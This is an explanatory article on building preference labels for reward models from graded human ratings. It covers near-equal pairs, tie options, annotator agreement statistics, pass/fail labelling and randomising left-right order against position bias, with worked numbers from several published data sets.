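# Turning graded human ratings into preference labels for reward models: near-equal pairs, confidence filtering and left-right order

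## Graded ratings, pairwise labels and why near-equal pairs matter

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's output and returns a single number estimating how highly people would rate that output. Developers train it on human annotators' judgements, most often about which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Reward models are a core part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for adjusting a language model towards answers that people prefer. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer can use the score to keep the best of several outputs, or a training algorithm can use it as a reward signal and change the language model step by step so that its outputs score higher. Lambert reports a similar approach in image generation, where Midjourney shows users several pictures for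 each request and fine-tunes its models on which one they select.

Annotators usually give more information than which of two outputs they prefer. They may grade each output from 1 to 5, or report that one is "slightly" or "much" better. Lambert notes that the most common practice is still to reduce these ratings to a chosen output and a rejected one. This does little harm when one output is clearly better, but it causes problems for near-equal pairs, where the difference in quality is too small for annotators to detect reliably, because a person or a rule still has to pick a winner.

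### From one label to one training step

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the reward model's scores for outputs A and B, and Δr = r_A − r_B for the reward gap. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δr))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0.

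Training compares this prediction with the annotator's label. If the annotator chose A, the loss for that pair is:

loss = −ln P(A preferred to B) = ln(1 + e^(−Δr))

Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the chosen output relative to that of the rejected one. The size of the adjustment depends on the slope of the loss, which has magnitude 1 − P.

| Reward gap Δr | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B | Push towards A if the label is A |
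|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.119 |

At a gap of 0, the model assigns each response a probability of 0.5, and either label results in a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. As the gap grows in the direction of the label, the loss and its gradient both shrink. A label that points the other way results in a larger loss. For example, at a gap of 2 in favor of A, a vote for B results in a loss of 2.127 and a gradient of magnitude 0.881 that works to narrow the gap.

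This formula does not include the strength of the preference, so "slightly better" and "much better" become the same label. Some variants of the loss include it, but Lambert reports that none has become standard practice.

### Separate scores, graded comparisons and a data set that has both

Graded judgements come in two forms. A separate score is a rating of one output by itself. A graded comparison is a judgement of two outputs together that also states how much better one is. Separate scores take less work when there are many outputs per prompt. *HelpSteer* (2023) points out that the work of rating grows linearly with the number of outputs, while the work of comparing grows quadratically. If annotators compare every pair, nine outputs need 36 comparisons but only nine ratings.

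The price is coarseness. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a data set of human ratings of chatbot answers, the second-highest helpfulness grade means that a response is mostly helpful with some room for improvement, and the grade below it means that the response is partially helpful but misses the overall goal. A great many answers of different quality fit into either grade. (HelpSteer2 numbers its five grades 0 to 4. Other authors write them as 1 to 5, which leaves every gap unchanged.)

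*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added graded comparisons to the same data. Three to five annotators worked independently on each task, which consisted of a prompt and two responses. They first rated each response separately on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six graded preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) through "slightly better" on either side (−1 and +1) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3). The researchers left out a tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice. Annotators could also select "neither response is valid" when both responses were too poor to compare meaningfully. They wrote a justification for each choice. After cleaning, 7,118 pairs remained, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

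The same people gave both kinds of judgement in this data set, so the two can be compared directly. The two judgements mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But equal scores are weak evidence of equal quality, since Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

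### What a forced label does to a near-equal pair

Suppose A and B are near-equal and the annotator must pick one. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) spells out the assumption behind ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which is that a label is a random draw and its chance of being A equals the share of the population that prefers A. For a near-equal pair that share is about one half, so the label is close to a coin flip. If it comes out as A, the training algorithm receives only "A". At a reward gap of 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap then has magnitude 0.5, the same as it would if A were an excellent answer and B were nonsense.

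In principle, the flips cancel out. If the training data contained the same pair many times with the labels evenly split, the average loss would be 0.693 at a gap of 0 and 0.813 at a gap of 1, so the model would settle at 0. But a data set often holds only one label per pair, so the flips have to cancel across different pairs that resemble each other. Liu and colleagues formalize this by assuming that labels are right on average. Under that assumption, coarse and fine-grained labels lead to the same expected loss over the whole population. With a limited number of examples, finer labels (such as those with a "same as" option) leave the model no more room to fit noise than win-or-lose labels do, and generally less. On this account, forced labels waste data but don't pull the model in any particular direction.

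That is the optimistic case, and it depends on the forced choices being random. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators should prefer the shorter response when two are otherwise tied. This is a sensible rule for getting consistent answers, but the label on a near-equal pair then records length, and a reward model trained on enough such labels can learn to reward brevity. Similarly, if annotators habitually picked the response on the right, the labels on these pairs would record position.

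A developer also cannot tell from forced choices how many of them were ties. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* for any data that records only A or B. If 60% of annotators choose A, it may be that 60% truly prefer A and 40% truly prefer B, or that 35% prefer A, 15% prefer B, and the other 50% see no difference and split evenly when forced to choose. The written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference do reveal some ties, because some annotators wrote that the two responses were equal, although the form gave them no way to record it.

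Reward models tend to score one response higher even when people see a tie. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels from two data sets and tested them on held-out pairs that most annotators had judged to be ties. On average, the models gave the higher-scored output a winning probability of 0.66 on one data set and 0.67 on the other, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.7. On pairs with a clear, undisputed winner, the figures were 0.79 and 0.75. The difference between ties and clear wins is smaller than one would hope, but the measure somewhat exaggerates the problem. It always uses the probability of the higher-scored output, so it cannot fall below 0.5, and small errors in either direction raise it instead of averaging out.

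### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the usual gauge of how much of this uncertainty a data set contains. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. It looks better than it is, since two people tossing coins would agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

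If two annotators agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For graded labels, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so labels three steps apart count nine times as much as labels one step apart.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, with missing ratings, and with whatever measure of distance between labels suits the task.

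Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the annotators were poor. If 60% of the pairs in a data set have an obvious winner and 40% are near-equal, perfectly careful annotators who must pick a winner will agree on all of the obvious pairs and half of the near-equal ones. Their raw agreement is then 80% and, if A and B win equally often, their kappa is 0.6, which falls short of 1 by the share of near-equal pairs.

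HelpSteer2-Preference reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for its raw preferences, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. The kappa rose to 0.878 after they removed outlying labels and uncertain pairs, even though the annotators were the same people. A published kappa therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was computed before or after cleaning.

### Why an average lands near zero

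When several annotators judge a pair, their labels may average close to zero for different reasons. On the −3 to +3 scale, the sets of labels (−1, +1), (−3, +1, +2) and (−3, −3, +3, +3) all average to zero.

- **Equal quality.** The annotators see little between the outputs and lean slightly one way or the other. A tie is the correct answer.
- **Careless rating.** One annotator misread the prompt, missed an error or clicked on the wrong side, and cancelled out colleagues who had it right. There is a real winner, and the average conceals it.
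- **Real disagreement.** Some people strongly prefer A and others strongly prefer B, for instance because one answer is long and thorough and the other is brief. No single label is correct, since the winner depends on whom one asks.

The spread of the labels helps identify equal quality, which produces mild labels. It is much less useful for distinguishing carelessness from real disagreement, because both can produce strong labels on opposite sides. Distinguishing them requires reading the outputs and the annotators' reasons, or collecting more ratings.

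Zhang and colleagues studied two data sets with several annotators per pair and found opposed preferences in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read 100 of these pairs from each data set to draw up a list of causes, then labelled another 50 from each, allowing more than one cause per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one valid reading contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, which one annotator may catch and another miss, contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotator error.

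This conclusion needs some care when applied to near-equal pairs, because Zhang and colleagues first excluded every pair on which all the annotators had chosen ties or slight preferences. Their percentages therefore describe fairly strong disagreements and mostly leave out the mild ones, where equal quality is the most likely explanation. They also did not measure carelessness itself.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs had an average preference that rounded to zero. The form offered no tie, so annotators must have disagreed about which response was better in each of these pairs. Wang and colleagues had already dropped pairs whose three closest labels spread over more than two points, so the labels behind each zero must be a mix of −1 and +1. That pattern fits equal quality better than it fits a clash of tastes, although a strong dissenting vote may have been removed earlier as an outlier.

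### A running example

Three annotators give separate scores from 1 to 5 to two outputs.

| | Output A | Output B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Annotator 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.67 | 3.33 | +0.33 |

The label for this pair depends on the rule used. A wins if the label goes to the response with the higher mean, but the pair is a tie if we round the mean gap to the nearest whole number or take a majority vote over the three differences. If the annotators had been forced to choose, annotator 1 would have picked A and the other two might as well have tossed coins. B would win the majority only if both coins came up B, so A would win three times in four, and all three annotators would agree on A one time in four.

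The cause is also unclear from the scores. In HelpSteer2's wording, annotator 1 rated A as mostly helpful and B as missing the overall goal, which is a substantial difference. This annotator may have noticed something the other two missed, or may have given the 3 by mistake. If the pair is used in training as a win for A, its loss starts at 0.693 with a reward gap of 0, the same as for a pair with scores of 5, 5, 5 against 1, 1, 1.

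### The order of the work

A team building a reward model first decides what to ask annotators and which answers to allow, and randomises which output appears on the left or first. It then converts the answers into wins, losses and possibly ties, and filters out pairs whose label it does not trust. Finally, it trains the reward model with either the Bradley-Terry loss or a tie model that gives ties their own probability, and tests the result on near-equal pairs as well as easy ones. Early omissions are hard to repair. For example, *BayesJudge* proves that if the form has no tie option, no analysis can recover from the forced choices alone how many of them were ties.

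## Choosing the question: separate scores, graded comparisons and a tie option

To collect preference labels, an organiser can ask annotators about one output at a time or two together. The common designs differ in what annotators can report.

| Question | Possible answers | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score | 1 to 5 for each output | Rough absolute quality | Differences within a grade |
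| Pass/fail | Pass or fail for each output | Whether an output clears a bar | All differences among passes and among fails |
| Two-way forced choice | A or B | Which output wins | Strength, ties, absolute quality |
| Three-way choice | A, tie or B | The winner, or that the annotator sees none | Strength, absolute quality |
| Graded comparison, no tie | "Slightly better" to "much better", either side | The winner and the strength | Whether a "slightly" was a guess; absolute quality |
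| Graded comparison with "about the same" | As above, plus a middle option | Winner, strength and ties | Absolute quality |

In the running example, A's scores were 4, 4 and 3 and B's were 3, 4 and 3, so a comparison yields one vote for A and two ties or guesses. If the annotators answer in line with their scores, a pass/fail question with a pass mark of 4 gives a much firmer result. A passes and B fails, each by two votes to one, so A is the clear winner under a majority rule. With a pass mark of 3, both outputs pass unanimously, so the question doesn't distinguish them.

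### Forcing a choice or offering a tie

A tie option lets a hurried annotator skip a careful comparison, since "about equal" is a defensible answer to almost any pair. Wang and colleagues left it out of HelpSteer2-Preference for this reason, hoping that annotators would look harder at small differences. But on near-equal pairs, annotators may look harder and still find no difference, and without a tie option they then have to guess.

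The best evidence for forcing is the consistent preference that these annotators showed in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. It looks as if the forced choice brought out differences that the scores had missed, but guessing could account for a good part of it. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose that nobody sees any difference and everyone picks "slightly better" for one side at random:

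- With three annotators, all three agree one time in four, and the pair then counts as a preference.
- With four annotators, at least three agree in 10 cases out of 16, or 62.5%.
- With five annotators, at least three always agree, so every such pair ends up with a winner.

With a mix of three, four and five annotators per task, a figure of 45.5% could reflect many real preferences or very few. The written justifications offer some protection, although people can usually justify a choice they have already made. Some differences in the scores also failed to appear on the forced scale. In 7.4% of samples, the annotators' choices averaged to no preference even though the two helpfulness scores were at least one point apart. Wang and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among annotators.

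How often do annotators use a tie option when they have one? Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, trained a video reward model called VideoReward and tested it on about 26,500 pairs of videos for which annotators could answer "A wins", "tie" or "B wins". Their results imply that annotators chose a tie in about 59% of pairs when judging motion, 47% when judging visual quality, 37% when judging how well the video matched the prompt, and 42% when judging overall quality. (These are the accuracies of a random scorer whose tie threshold the researchers tuned for best accuracy. With this many ties, a random scorer does best by calling every pair a tie, so its accuracy equals the share of ties.)

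These tie rates are high enough to raise concerns about fence-sitting, but they differ by more than 20 percentage points between questions about the same pairs, so annotators weren't simply choosing "tie" throughout. Neither project tested the same pairs both with and without a tie option, so we can't tell how many of these ties hide a preference.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to the tie option in *SoliReward*, a project on reward models for video. Annotators need a common standard for how small a difference counts as a tie, and such a standard is hard to write down. Without one, some annotators will mark a tie where others mark a slight preference for the same pair. The option therefore moves the ambiguity from the border between A and B to the borders between A and a tie and between a tie and B.

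The objection is fair, but confusing a tie with a slight preference is a smaller error than confusing a win with a loss. The number of people who judge each pair seems to matter more. With one label per pair, only a tie option can show that the annotator saw no difference. With three or more labels on a graded scale, forcing a choice is easier to defend because split votes reveal many of the near-equal pairs. This works only if the organiser keeps all the votes. Keeping only the three most similar labels out of five turns a 3–2 split between mild preferences into a unanimous result.

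### Scores and comparisons as training data

VideoReward's training data allow a direct test of whether to ask annotators for scores or comparisons. Liu and colleagues collected 16,000 prompts, used 12 video generators to make 108,000 videos from them, and formed 182,000 pairs, each with two videos from different generators. Annotators gave every pair separate win, tie or loss labels for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (fidelity to the prompt). The same annotators also scored every video from 1 to 5. Three people judged each sample independently, and another reviewer settled disagreements.

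The researchers then trained two kinds of reward model from the same 2-billion-parameter base. They trained one to predict the 1-to-5 score with a squared-error loss, and the other on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They repeated this on increasingly large portions of the data and measured accuracy on pairs from a validation set of 13,000 whose prompts never appeared in training. Both kinds improved with more data, but the models trained on comparisons were more accurate at every data size. Liu and colleagues attribute this advantage to pairs in which two videos have the same score but annotators can still see a difference between them.

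The size of the advantage depends on the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent on VideoReward's own benchmark and on GenAI-Bench, which has shorter clips, mostly from older generators. In the "with ties" columns, a model must also identify the pairs that annotators called ties.

| Test | Scores, no ties | Comparisons, no ties | Scores, with ties | Comparisons, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
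| Visual quality | 73.6 | 77.1 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Motion quality | 65.6 | 73.5 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Text alignment | 71.0 | 71.6 | 52.6 | 53.1 |
| Overall | 70.2 | 72.6 | 58.4 | 61.2 |
| GenAI-Bench | 71.1 | 71.2 | 48.3 | 47.7 |

When the test leaves out ties, the model trained on comparisons is well ahead on motion and visual quality, and barely ahead on text alignment and GenAI-Bench. When the test includes ties, the model trained on scores is slightly better on visual quality, motion quality and GenAI-Bench. A likely reason is that the plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only pairs with a winner, whereas the scores also cover videos of equal quality. (Liu and colleagues' final model uses a loss that includes ties.) The test labels were also comparisons, which favors the model trained on comparisons. Since the two models differed in both labels and loss, the experiment doesn't show how much each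 contributed.

HelpSteer2-Preference reports less favourable results for comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons reached 91.5%. Weighting each comparison by the strength of the preference raised the latter figure to 92.7%. The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information annotators gave. On these numbers, a developer who kept only the winner of each graded comparison would lose most of the benefit of grading.

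The two kinds of judgement also worked well together. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on scores, trained it further on the strength-weighted comparisons, and reached 93.7%. In early experiments, however, deriving preferences from differences between separate scores gave weaker Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time don't have a ranking in mind. An organiser who plans to train on comparisons therefore has some reason to ask for them directly.

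A third matched study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), measures agreement between human judges and does not test reward models. It used 150 Chinese paintings, 50 in each of three categories. Five experts per category scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five aesthetic dimensions and also compared pairs of paintings, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and comparisons had the higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension.

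The better agreement required many more judgements. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave 3,750 scores, so each expert's comparison-based ranking used about 24 comparisons per painting and dimension, while the score-based ranking used one score. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remains when they equalise the number of judgements, so the extra data cannot fully explain it. A five-point scale also forces many ties in a ranking of 50 paintings.

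However, the comparisons only put the paintings in order and did not show whether the best one deserved a 5 or a 3. To fix the scale, Zhao and colleagues used anchors, which were paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Final scores from two different ranking methods differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them. Reward models trained on comparisons have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues note that the output of a Bradley-Terry model only has meaning relative to other responses to the same prompt, while a model trained on scores can be used to discard every response below a fixed quality level. An organiser who needs both rankings and absolute scores could collect comparisons for every pair and separate scores for a smaller sample.

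### Pass/fail judgements

SoliReward instead simplifies the judgement of single outputs. Lian and colleagues asked annotators to pass or fail each video on physical plausibility, subject deformity and fidelity to the prompt. They argue that intermediate grades cause much of the noise in separate scores, because annotators have to decide whether a borderline video is a 3 or a 4. As an example, they cite VideoScore, an earlier video reward model trained on multi-level scores, whose annotators had an agreement (kappa) below 0.1 in one trial.

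To test their design, they gave five annotators both tasks on a subset of the data.

| Task | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss's kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail on one video | 0.494 | 0.493 | 77% |
| Comparison of two videos | 0.352 | 0.349 | 55% |

The raw figures are only comparable if both tasks had the same number of answer options, because people agree by luck more often when there are fewer options. *SoliReward* does not state the options for the comparison task, but the reported numbers narrow them down. Fleiss's kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators, and rearranging its formula gives:

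chance agreement = (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

Chance agreement comes to 0.55 for pass/fail and 0.30 for comparisons, so the 22-point gap in raw agreement greatly overstates the difference between the two tasks. Chance agreement cannot be lower than 0.50 with two options or 0.33 with three, so the comparison task must have had at least four options if raw agreement is the average over pairs of annotators, as in the formula for kappa.

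Alpha and kappa are still higher for pass/fail. Some of the remaining gap may come from how the coefficients count disagreements. Alpha and kappa are almost identical, as one would expect if alpha treated every mismatch as equally serious. In that case, if the four or more options included grades of strength, one rater choosing "slightly better" and another choosing "much better" for the same video would count as a complete disagreement.

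A comparison covers two videos, while a pass/fail label covers one. If annotators agree on 77.3% of single videos, and agreement is independent across videos, they will agree on both videos in a pair about 60% of the time (0.773 × 0.773). Chance agreement on both would be about 31%, so pass/fail labels would have a kappa of about 0.42 per pair, against 0.35 for comparisons, which is a much smaller advantage than on single videos.

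The sample was also small. If alpha did use all-or-nothing disagreement, it exceeds Fleiss's kappa by (1 − kappa) / n, where n is the total number of labels. The reported values then imply about 60 pairs and 70 to 80 single videos. I would not choose pass/fail based on this test alone. It also doesn't contradict the result from the paintings, because Zhao and colleagues compared rankings built from five-point scores with rankings built from comparisons, and answering two-option questions about visible defects is a different task from grading beauty.

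### Building pairs across prompts

To train a Bradley-Terry model on SoliReward's pass/fail labels, Lian and colleagues first convert them into preference pairs. They treat every video that passed as better than every video that failed, even when the two come from different prompts. If one prompt's only video passed and another prompt's only video failed, the two videos form a pair that neither prompt could supply by itself. A set of 1,000 videos with 600 passes and 400 fails would give 240,000 possible pairs with a winner.

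The researchers drew 350,000 pairs, each with one passing and one failing video, from about 250,000 labelled training videos. They added 150,000 pairs of two passing videos, which their loss treats as ties. They did not treat two failing videos as a tie, because one may have a slightly odd hand and the other a melting face.

Two videos that both pass can also differ in quality, so before counting a shared pass as a tie, Lian and colleagues suggest checking whether it means that any difference on that dimension is negligible. This may be true for a question about whether a person has the right number of limbs, but it isn't for one about whether a video is attractive, because a pass there covers everything from acceptable to beautiful.

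Pairing videos across prompts is risky because some prompts are harder than others. A video of a vase on a table has fewer ways to go wrong than a video of gymnasts, so a reward model could raise its accuracy on such pairs by learning to prefer vases. This matters less when a developer only compares outputs for the same prompt, since a bonus shared by all of them cancels out, but learning to prefer vases doesn't help the model judge which gymnastics video is better.

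Lian and colleagues found little sign that cross-prompt pairing does harm. For plausibility and deformity, models trained on cross-prompt and same-prompt pairs both scored 76.7–76.8% on held-out videos. On videos from other generators, they scored 79.5% with cross-prompt pairs and 79.2% with same-prompt pairs. For fidelity to the prompt, cross-prompt pairs gave 76.4% on held-out videos and 60.3% on the others, compared with 76.7% and 59.3% for same-prompt pairs. Cross-prompt pairing therefore looks like a reasonable way to use prompts that have only one video, though it gives no more detail about good outputs than the pass/fail labels did.

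### Wording the grades

An organiser who chooses graded comparisons must also define the grades. Liu and colleagues, in their work on ordinal feedback, propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. "Slightly worse" would mean 25%, and "the same" would mean 50%. Training can then use these values directly as labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% share corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10.

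The definition gives annotators a common reference point, but it changes the question from how large a difference is to how many people would agree on the winner. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, the difference is tiny, but nearly everyone would prefer the clean version, so "slightly better" would be the wrong label under the 75% wording. A long and a short answer may be very different and still split the population evenly. The 75% wording suits Bradley-Terry training, which predicts the share of people who prefer each answer. However, annotators have to guess what others think, and Liu and colleagues' theory holds only if those guesses are right on average.

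Leaving the grades vague also has a drawback, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has more than 40,000 samples rated on the same forced scale as HelpSteer2-Preference. Preferences clustered around "better" on either side for general, science and coding tasks, but around zero for multilingual tasks, which had many more "slightly better" labels. The researchers suggest that the two annotation companies may have trained their workers differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier.

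Neither explanation fits perfectly. Scale AI, which supplied the strong judgements, had also supplied HelpSteer2-Preference, where preferences clustered around zero. The coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones but still produced strong judgements. Because the same wording produced quite different distributions, a "slightly better" from one group of annotators may not mean the same as one from another. Having both groups label a shared set of pairs would show whether the annotators or the tasks were responsible.

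### One question for each quality dimension

A single question about overall quality also leaves annotators to decide how much each aspect matters. If video A has sharper images and video B has smoother motion, two people can see the same differences and still choose different winners. VideoReward avoids this by asking about each dimension separately and defining it in the guidelines. Visual quality covers sharpness, detail and anything else visible in a still frame. Motion quality covers stability, natural movement and whether anything moves at all. An annotator can then choose A on visual quality and B on motion, where an overall question might have produced a tie.

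Separate questions give annotators more work, and someone still has to combine the answers. Liu and colleagues average the three scores with equal weights, which is a value judgement that annotators would otherwise have made. More dimensions don't guarantee a better reward model. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a model trained on helpfulness scores alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five rating dimensions. Separate questions are most useful when developers want to adjust the weights later, or when annotators keep disagreeing about which aspect should decide the winner.

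## Randomising left-right order and measuring position bias

Some annotators tend to favour the output on one side, or the one shown first or second, for reasons unrelated to the outputs themselves. This is called position bias. It matters most for near-equal pairs, where the outputs give annotators little reason to prefer either one. If one system's outputs always appear in the favoured position, the labels overstate that system's quality, and the reward model learns to give its style higher scores.

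### Assigning and recording the order

Order randomisation breaks the link between system and side. It takes five steps:

1. **Draw the order afresh for each showing**, meaning each time one annotator sees one pair. The draw must not depend on which system made an output, how long the output is or which one finished loading first.
2. **Store the displayed order** next to the annotator's raw answer.
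3. **Map the answer back** from "left" or "right" to the output that was there.
4. **Balance the orders across annotators**, so that about half of those who judge a pair see each layout.
5. **Show some pairs in both orders**, to measure the bias directly.

The left-right order is best drawn separately for each annotator. If it is drawn once per pair, the sides still balance over the whole data set, but position bias pushes all the votes on a given pair towards the same side. Suppose annotators who see no difference pick the right-hand output 55% of the time. If they all see the same layout, the right-hand output wins the majority 57.5% of the time with three annotators and 59% with five, so collecting more votes makes the problem worse. In the running example, where two of the three annotators are guessing, A should win the majority 75% of the time. It wins 70% of the time if everyone sees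 A on the left, and 80% if everyone sees it on the right. A separate draw for each annotator restores the 75%.

Even when the left-right order is drawn independently for each annotator, all three annotators of a pair will see the same order one time in four. An organiser can prevent this by shuffling a short list of orders and giving one to each annotator. For four annotators, the list contains each order twice. For three, it contains one order twice and the other once, with the repeated order chosen at random. *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task* (2026) similarly combines random order with balancing, although its judges are AI models.

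Storing the display order with each vote lets analysts estimate position bias later. *Copilot Arena* (2025), a platform on which programmers choose between two models' code, records each vote with the top model as +1, the bottom model as −1, and the outcome as whether the top model won. With data in this form, an analyst can estimate the bias by adding a single constant to the Bradley-Terry model.

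Converting ratings back to the original output order is simple but easy to get wrong. On a scale from −3 to +3, the sign must flip whenever the outputs were swapped. If the software doesn't flip it, every label from a swapped showing is reversed, and raters will appear to disagree even when an excellent answer is paired with nonsense. Showing a few pairs with an obvious winner in both orders during a pilot will expose the error.

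### Video and audio

Two videos can play side by side, but two audio clips have to play one after the other, so the annotator compares a clip that has just ended with the memory of an earlier one. The software should randomise which clip plays first and record the order. If annotators choose what to play and when to replay it, it should also record those choices.

Two clips that play one after the other on different sides of the screen have both a left-right order and a playing order. If the left clip always plays first, randomly choosing which clip goes on the left balances both orders, but an analyst can't tell whether a bias came from the side or the timing. Randomising the two orders separately produces four layouts and lets the analyst estimate each effect.

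The direction of the bias may also depend on the question. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that GPT-4o-Audio favoured the first clip on two sets of speech recordings. But when asked which speaker talked faster, it picked whichever clip came second, in both orders, in 49.2% of cases. People may behave differently from a model, but these results are a reason to audit each question separately when annotators rate several dimensions.

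### Position bias as a shift in log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B equal the reward gap Δr. Position bias can enter as a shift b towards the favoured side:

P(A preferred, with A on the favoured side) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δr + b)))

P(A preferred, with A on the other side) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δr − b)))

The idea comes from Davidson and Beaver (1977). *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives their formula as γπ_i / (γπ_i + π_j), where π_i and π_j are the competitors' strengths and γ is the advantage of being first or playing at home. Writing each strength as e^r and γ as e^b gives the first equation above. Their advantage multiplies a competitor's strength, whereas an alternative version adds a fixed amount to it. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) prefers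 the multiplicative version, partly because the value of the order effect does not depend on the competitors' strengths. Standard software can fit the model, including the R package that *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes.

The table shows what a large bias, b = 1, does at different reward gaps.

| Reward gap Δr | P(A) without bias | A on the favoured side | A on the other side | Difference between sides | Average of both orders |
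|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.041 | 0.973 |

The same shift moves the probability by 46 percentage points on a near-equal pair and by 4 points on a pair with a gap of 4, because a small shift b in log-odds changes a probability p by about b × p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

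The last column shows the effect of randomising. At a gap of 0 the average is exactly 0.5, so neither output gains. At a gap of 1, A should win 73% of the time but wins only 69%, because some annotators still choose by side. Randomising removes the systematic direction of the bias but leaves noise, so training a model without an order term on that 69% would give a gap of about 0.80 instead of 1. With b = 0.2, the average at a gap of 1 is 0.729, against an unbiased 0.731. For a bias of that size, the remaining noise hardly matters, and almost all of the harm comes from failing to randomise.

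A single value of b is a simplification. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) points out that models of this kind assume the same order effect at every level of strength. In annotation, b could well be larger for long answers, which are harder to hold in mind. But a constant b already predicts a stronger effect on close pairs, so finding one isn't evidence that b varies. *AudioJudge*, for example, found that position bias grew as the quality gap between clips narrowed, as one would expect from the table.

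### How strongly position affects people

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. Excluding tasks that averaged to no preference leaves about 7,100, of which Response 2 won 53.3%. That is more than five standard errors from an even split, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Most of the difference comes from slight preferences, which favoured Response 2 by 18.5% to 14.8% of all tasks. Stronger preferences split almost evenly, at 23.1% to 21.7%.

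Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators may have a recency bias, favouring the response they read later. Or Response 2 may have won because it was better, if stronger AI systems supplied it more often. The data cannot separate the two explanations because the order was not assigned independently of the system. In a randomised data set, strong systems appear equally often on both sides, so any extra preference for one side has to come from the annotators.

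The concentration in slight preferences could be explained by position bias or by the systems behind Response 2 being only a little better. The separate helpfulness scores favoured Response 2 in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%, but they don't show which explanation is right. The same people scored both responses before comparing them, so a habit tied to order could have affected the scores as well. An analyst who knew which system wrote each response could compare the same two systems in both orders.

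Wang and colleagues describe position bias in the follow-up data set, HelpSteer3-Preference, as low because the mean preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, with a standard deviation of 1.95. But the standard deviation measures how much preferences vary from pair to pair, and with 40,000 samples even a tiny mean could reflect a real lean. The overall mean also combines leans in opposite directions. Coding tasks had a mean of −0.128, more than six standard errors from zero in the direction of Response 1, while the other three categories leaned slightly towards Response 2. These leans are small and, as with the earlier data set, could come from the placement of models or from the annotators.

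*PerSo* (2026), a test of how well AI models and people understand persuasion, has a more extreme version of the problem. The correct answer was in the second position in most of the items that people saw, so a person who answered well would seem to favour that position.

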